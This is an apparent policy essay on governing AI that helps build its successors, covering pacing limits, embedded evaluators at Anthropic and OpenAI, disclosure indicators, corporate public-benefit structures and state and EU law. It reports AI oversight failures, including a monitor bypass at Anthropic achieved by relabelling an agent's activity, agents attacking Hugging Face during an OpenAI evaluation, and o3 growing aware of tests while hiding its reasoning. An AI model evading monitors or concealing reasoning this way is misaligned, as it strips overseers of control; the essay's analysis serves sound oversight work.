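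The restrictions could also lead to a sudden burst of progress when they end. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. A restriction on computing power leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and companies can then largely catch up. The reallocation plan carries this risk because the chips remain in place and a company could quickly return them to research. Lifting the cap gradually would reduce the risk if the companies complied.

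### The politics of an undefined idea

Pacing has attracted support partly because people can agree on it without agreeing on what it involves. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco that grows and shrinks by the week. Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, opposes a pause because development might have to resume later from a worse position. Pacing seems more attractive because governments could allow faster development when security is good and slow it when institutions cannot keep up.

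Leicht thinks nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can claim benefits that no actual rule would deliver. Anthropic's trial and a 15% cap both count as pacing, so a politician who endorses pacing could vote for either, although the trial might delay research automation by two weeks and the cap might delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

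Leicht expects governments to try it eventually anyway, perhaps after more incidents or once policymakers hear about recursive self-improvement. If nobody has worked out the details by then, governments will adopt a flawed version. Leicht and Singer (2026) add in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, already can't keep up with AI. Some of the political resistance comes from fear of losing to China, though Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's roughly ninefold lead in computing power is large enough to allow pacing.

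Companies could do some of the preparation before any law requires it. Audited disclosure would be useful under almost any version of pacing, and a company could build the logs now without slowing its research. Anthropic could also publish what it found, and how much research its older models did, during each 14-day wait in its trial. This would give regulators some evidence about how long a wait should be.

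## Outside evaluators inside the companies, and what companies must report

An auditor needs access inside a company to check its compute logs or confirm that a new model completed its waiting period. Outside testers have rarely had that access. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given independent groups early versions of its models before release, and other developers do much the same. The testers usually reach the model over the internet and never see the systems in which the company uses it. An embedded evaluator instead works inside the company, with access close to an employee's.

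### What tests of finished models miss

Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also tamper with its successor during internal deployment, long before outsiders could test it.

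*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that covert misbehaviour can increase during training and then stop being visible, because the model learns to describe its reasoning innocuously. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who saw only the finished model would miss this trend and the training data behind it.

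Some faults lie outside the model, so tests of the model alone won't find them. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one software setting gave an agent's activity a different label, which let it bypass the monitors. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

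If outside evaluators made two three-week visits a year, 46 weeks would be left uncovered, and in that time a developer might deploy several new models and change its monitors more than once. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### Where the comparison with bank examiners fails

In the September essay that called for pacing, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, whose role shows the practical benefits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The examiners get to know how the bank works, and they don't have to negotiate access after something goes wrong.

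But bank examiners have legal authority to examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop unsafe practices. The rule for American slaughterhouses is stricter, since a plant may not operate without a federal inspector present.

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees, ties that would probably require an accountant to withdraw from a client's audit.

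Embedded evaluators can find problems even without authority over the company, as the March visit showed, and they can tell people what they find. But Gyges is right that they can't make the company fix those problems.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's employee-like access on October 15. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluating the company, but with less access and more limited rights to publish.

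A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with narrower jobs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give others. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside models.

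| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks and safety practices | Employee-like and ongoing | Its own reports, with narrow redactions and no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
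| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
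| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should at least make any pattern of refusals visible.

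The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for a self-improving loop. Transluce will test at least one such model, and such a model may already be helping to build its successor, but the public will see only the results for released models. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes over access and redactions if executives haven't resolved them.

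Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to contradict its official account.

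METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration. Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment. Anthropic pays Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

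According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that an attacker could use. But if a company started using a new model internally every month, a 90-day delay would mean it had introduced three more models by the time the public learned about a fault.

**Termination.** Apollo's and Transluce's pilots have fixed lengths. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, and Transluce's announcement gives no terms for ending the pilot early. Anthropic's commitment has no end date, but it is voluntary. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses that would let a developer block a report and disclose only that a review took place. Such clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but developers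 would be most tempted to use them when the findings were bad.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is the best test so far of what the public learns from this kind of access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it did this to keep rivals from using its confidential information to speed up their own work.

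The access still revealed that Anthropic's public wording, though not false, sounded much more certain than the company was. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true one exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

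Readers still have to take METR's reasoning largely on trust. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Anthropic's reason is fair, since a description of how it sped up its research could help rivals do the same. But that reason applies to nearly all the evidence on this subject. Amodei's proposed terms would let a company redact commercially sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Even under that rule, an evaluator might publish an alarming conclusion without being allowed to show the evidence for it. Letting a second evaluator or a government agency read the full version would help, because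 someone outside both METR and Anthropic could check the reasoning.

### Too few people to do the work

Placing six permanent evaluators at each of ten developers would take 60 people. Some would need the skills of senior alignment researchers, whom the developers also want to hire. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Money doesn't seem to be its main constraint, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluation groups to take staff away from research and pre-release testing, at least until the field grows.

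The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a shortage of resources affects outside evaluators' work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

A shortage of qualified evaluators also makes strict independence harder. Senior bank examiners face a one-year ban on taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. But if companies excluded everyone with past connections to a developer, few qualified people would be left. Charnock and colleagues would rather have evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest and regularly let colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings.

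Large consultancies could supply more people, but this would solve only part of the problem. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

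### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

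The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence isn't enough to establish who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict how staff share sensitive material, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But whatever the reason for the firings, staff who are unsure what they may share will probably tell evaluators less. Developers could reduce that problem by writing down what employees may tell evaluators, through which channels, and who decides in doubtful cases.

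### Four things companies could report

Regular reports from every developer would provide figures even on companies that have no outside evaluators working inside them. In GovAI's September paper, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, say they want policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. They find that existing rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what to measure.

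GovAI's summary lists four indicators. The first is the extent of automation, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces. A company could have people grade how much AI did on a random sample of finished projects. The result depends on how the company divides up the work, because splitting one automated task into ten small ones would raise AI's share. Anthropic publishes a figure, the 26% for August, but it used its own categories and a Claude grader. OpenAI publishes agent workdays, which measure how much AI is used. Google told METR that AI is used in almost all work that involves writing code, "to different degrees depending on the task", which is too vague for outsiders to track.

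The pace of progress is harder to reduce to one number. An auditor could fix a level of ability and ask how much computing power a company needs to reach it. If training took 10^25 operations last year and 2.5 × 10^24 this year, the company's methods have become four times as efficient. But some methods help large models far more than small ones, so the answer depends on the size of the model tested. Tuning models to a benchmark can also make progress look faster than it is. The public has OpenAI's perplexity scores and METR's partly redacted estimate for Anthropic, but no common measure for comparing them.

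GovAI wants to know how a company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Payroll records and compute logs would supply most of this information. But spending can badly understate AI's contribution. If agents work ten hours at $4 an hour for every hour a person works at $150, AI accounts for 91% of the hours but only 21% of the cost. No leading developer seems to publish the three-way split.

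The last indicator is AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or let a new model work on its successor. A company could log who proposed each decision, who wrote the analysis, and how often a person rejected the AI's recommendation. A rejection rate near zero might mean that the recommendations were excellent or that nobody was reading them, so an auditor would need to examine some cases. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system, but no company appears to publish such counts.

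### Why the spending figures matter

The spending split sounds like the dullest of the four, but it could help show whether automated research would lead to runaway progress. GovAI uses a simple model in which A is the quality of a company's AI software and E is the amount of research labour:

Growth of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A higher λ means extra labour brings more progress, and a higher β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once AI does all the research, labour (E) rises in proportion to software quality (A). The percentage growth rate then depends on A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the last.

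Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before (0.5^0.39). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

This is a weak basis for a forecast. In two of the three areas, the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would slow down instead. The model also leaves out limits on data and computing power. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Detailed spending data, which only the companies have, would help separate the two.

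### What whistleblower protection adds

Companies would compile all these figures themselves. An employee who worked on the automation figure would know if a manager had redefined a task to lower it, but an auditor might not. Whistleblower protection lets that employee report the problem to an outside authority, with some legal defence against being fired. It also covers matters outside an evaluator's agreed scope, including attempts to mislead the evaluator.

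Evaluators also need protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer promise not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and that the contract preserve their existing whistleblowing rights. Otherwise, an evaluator who reported a danger and got no response from the company might have to choose between staying silent and risking a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues also want serious unresolved concerns to go to the board and, as the system matures, to a government body.

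Whistleblower protection only helps if someone has noticed a problem. When AI systems propose, run and review most of the experiments, fewer employees see any given decision, so there may be no one in a position to report a problem.

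## Building public benefit into development decisions

Evaluators and whistleblowers can tell a company that it is doing something dangerous, but someone with authority must then be willing to act on the warning even if the company loses money. Public-benefit duties are meant to make that more likely. Some give directors a legal reason to put the public ahead of shareholders, and others require the company to set aside part of its resources or profits.

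A duty to benefit the public has to apply to large, infrequent decisions, such as how to divide computing power, which principles to train a model on, whether to start using a model, and who gets the profits. It can't work as a test on every change. An agent can try out a new data filter in hours, but a medical discovery made with the resulting model might take ten years to help anyone, and nobody could trace the benefit back to the filter.

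### What the corporate form requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, as is OpenAI's commercial arm. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

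This gives directors more freedom but doesn't require them to use it. They can delay a profitable model for safety reasons, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's listing, explains that the form protects them from investor lawsuits if they do. They can also weigh the same three interests and release the model, because the law doesn't set how much weight each one gets. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

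Only shareholders can sue over the balance. Delaware requires them to hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives a closing price of $88.91 for November 20, at which $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. A member of the public who is harmed by a model has no claim under this duty. (Directors' general duty to oversee the company is a separate legal question.)

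### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought the corporate form was too weak. The Trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors and elect four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three.

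The Trust's influence on a training run is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a run, they would have to rely on the directors they had elected, or replace them, and the run might be over by then. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on releases.

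The Trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. When the Trust fills a designated one of its four seats, or removes that director without cause, a board committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网. The founders' three directors would need only that seat for a majority. Mowshowitz probably has this in mind when concluding that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

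Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) cites the charter for this requirement but notes that the trust agreement was still unpublished in October. The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, but neither it nor the directors it chose are publicly known to have blocked a training run or a release.

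### The OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on paper. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the most important commitment, that on safety and security the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

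The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. Otherwise, the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule management on a release | The board, most of which the Trust elects | The Foundation's safety committee |
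| Who can go to court | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Such shareholders, and the two attorneys general |
| Known use of the power | Appointing directors | Two formal requests to delay a model |

The two requests came to light when Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. He said there had been no pushback, and that the committee's requests for more data had delayed other models too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, quotes the testimony but points out that nobody outside knows when or why the committee acted. Still, the testimony is evidence against what Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

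A power to halt releases comes late in development, though. The attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing unreleased models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff traced suspicious behaviour to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

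The committee also has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. That could cover training and internal deployment, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained how it interprets those words. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. The committee would be much more useful for overseeing self-improving AI if OpenAI needed its approval before using a new model for AI research, and if it received incident reports directly.

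Its members may also have divided loyalties. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that OpenAI must have two such directors within a year, and Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board that September seems to have met the condition. The other directors sit on both boards, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

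If OpenAI broke its commitments, California could take the dispute to a San Francisco court. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* adds that both attorneys general reserved the right to ask a court to intervene. They also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up its control, which matters because OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner.

### Reserving resources for public goods

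A company can promise resources without having to measure the benefit they produce. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Fortune, 2024) that the team never received close to that amount and that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

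Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety research's share of computing power would have shrunk as the company's total grew, because the promise was for 20% of the 2023 amount. If the total grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of it. A promise meant to make safety research keep pace with capability research has to be a share of current computing power. Outsiders also need a way to check it, which the audited logs proposed for enforcing limits on research compute would provide.

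Financial commitments are easier to verify but can be small relative to the size of a company's business. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. That is about 0.3% of the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments, mostly for computing, that fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's initial commitment is much larger, at $25 billion for healthcare and protections against AI's risks, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*.

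The California undertakings require OpenAI to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research access that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the Foundation could use this power to get an unreleased model for medical research or engineers for its safety committee.

Early access can also help people defend themselves before a dangerous ability spreads. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release and, through Project Glasswing, let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in important software. This changed who got the model first, but not whether Anthropic could use it in its own research.

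Many of these activities also make money. Anthropic says its safety research, biomedical work and discounts for nonprofits have both public benefit and "for-profit value", and keeps them inside the company for that reason. An auditor could confirm how much a company spent on such work, but would struggle to say how much of it the company would have done anyway.

### Public input into a model's principles

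The principles a model is trained on affect everything it does afterwards, including any work on its successor, so choosing them is the public's earliest chance to have an influence. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried letting members of the public write these principles.

About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, used an online tool called Polis to propose rules for an AI and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, kept statements with support across opinion groups, and turned these into a constitution, a written list of principles. They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. In this kind of training, a model uses the principles to criticise and revise answers, and later to judge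 which of two answers follows them better.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues found that the two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The models trained on them did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who compared them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

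Public input did not make the model worse, at least in a small experiment in one country. But the researchers got a usable constitution partly by leaving out what people disagreed about. For example, participants were split on whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, and the constitution included no principle on that question. A model will still face such questions, and its answers will depend on other choices the company made in training.

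In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge how models should respond to sensitive requests, compared their views with its own rules for model behaviour, and changed some of the rules where they differed. Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, is a much longer document written mainly by its own staff. In all of these cases the company chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Public input will remain consultation unless somebody outside the company can require the company to act on it.

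### Whether trained principles reach the next model

If the company trains a new model from scratch, it has to teach the old model's principles again. The written principles carry over unchanged, but the old model may generate the training examples and grade the new model's answers, so its interpretation of the principles can affect what the new model learns.

There is some evidence that how developers teach principles matters a lot. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people about ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas themselves, even though facing a dilemma is very different from advising someone else about one. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the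 test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

The last result is a reason for caution about making public benefit a scored target, because a model could learn to satisfy the score and behave no better elsewhere. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has since been more pessimistic about alignment training in general. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since one method can generalise better than another without being reliable.

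Traits that nobody intended to pass on can spread more easily. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers alone, and it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models had different base models, so it may be weaker between generations than between versions of one model.

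A company can't assume that a publicly chosen principle still works just because it remains in the training documents. It would have to test each successor model on situations the training team had never seen, preferably written by people outside the company, and compare the results with those of the first model trained on that principle.

### Sharing the gains

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The expected cost of agreeing would be low because such profits seemed unlikely. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

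With world output at roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe its first payment when its profits passed $120 billion. A company that earned $2 trillion in a year would owe about $171 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing today. Mowshowitz puts its revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its adjusted operating margin at 11%, which would mean an annual profit of about $7 billion.

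Current plans give away shares instead, which have value long before a windfall arrives. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's chair valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion and said the Foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion. The restructuring that set this stake also removed an earlier cap on investors' profits, under which the nonprofit would have kept everything above the limit. The public therefore gained more in ordinary outcomes but lost its claim to most of the profits in the extreme outcomes that windfall clauses were designed for.

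In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may, but does not have to, add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The announcement leaves some doubt about whether each 50% rise is measured from the baseline or from the previous step. If the company's value rose tenfold, the fund could reach 41% if each rise is measured from the baseline, or 15% if each is measured from the previous step.

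The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which wants to be able to make donations or pay particular groups of people directly. As a result, the fund won't have the oversight by an independent board and charity regulators that the OpenAI Foundation has. As of late October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic says that the fund and earlier pledges together commit about 20% of its shares to public benefit.

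Sharing profits doesn't make AI development safer, and it can give the recipients a reason to want faster development. For example, the people who would have to order a long pause at OpenAI sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which would lose about $20 billion if the pause cut OpenAI's value by a tenth. That is nearly as much as the Foundation's first commitment to healthcare and AI protections.

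### Whether commercial success serves the mission

The companies argue that success and public benefit go together. OpenAI says the nonprofit's resources will grow as the business does. Amodei argues more broadly, in what he calls the "Race to the Top", that a company attracting staff and customers through responsible practices puts pressure on its rivals to copy them, and more pressure if it is in the lead. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission.

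This argument has some support, since OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. But Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, and for a self-improving loop that harm could easily outweigh the benefit of influence. Critics also doubt how much a company will give up once it depends on growth. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

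Anthropic's listing in November gave outside investors a large stake but few votes. Amazon owns about 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in shares that carry no general vote. The founders can outvote the public shareholders, but if the founders could not agree, their special share would be voted the same way as the ordinary shares, and ordinary shareholders would in effect choose three directors.

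Contracts may influence development decisions more than votes do. Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and that some of its shareholders are also suppliers whose contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing. There is no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to put pressure on the company. The listing also gave Anthropic some room to slow down, since the $117 billion it expects to keep would cover about 20 months of commitments at the coming year's rate. After that, it will need revenue that it can expect only if its models keep improving, and a director who wants to delay a model will have to explain how the company would pay its bills.

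## What the law can require and enforce

A director could defend delaying a model more easily if the law required the delay and applied to rivals too. The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union don't require such delays yet. They mostly require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they wrote and report certain incidents. Some of these duties already apply to models that a company uses only internally.

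### State laws and the EU's rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Their strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with them.

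| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Same | Same | Covers risks from development, but only for models placed on the market |
| Safety framework | Developer must publish it and follow it | Same | Same, from 2028 | Under the code, public summaries where needed to reduce risk |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, two days for some incidents and five for others |
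| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 | No annual audit, but developers must test models and document the results |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of global annual turnover |

The three state laws share much of their wording. AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) requires a company's framework to explain how the company reviews its safeguards when making "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". These provisions apply to a model that works on its successor, but the company chooses its own safeguards.

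The duty to follow the framework can make a voluntary promise legally binding. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, California's attorney general could seek a penalty if the company used a new model for capabilities research on day 10. But Anthropic could drop the wait from the framework, and would then have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement, and Illinois's SB 315 sets the same condition. But the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day in both states. None of the three state laws lets an official stop a training run because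 it looks dangerous.

The EU AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, according to the provision reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A company that kept its best model for internal research could therefore stay outside these rules.

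The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments for developers that sign it. According to the law firm BCLP, a developer that signs must send the EU's AI Office a safety report before placing a model on the market. This deadline still leaves a gap, because the model may already have helped to build the next one by then.

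### Which models and incidents count

The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold already looks too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted computing power as the laws do, most of the laws' duties don't apply to those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

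The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Most categories require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

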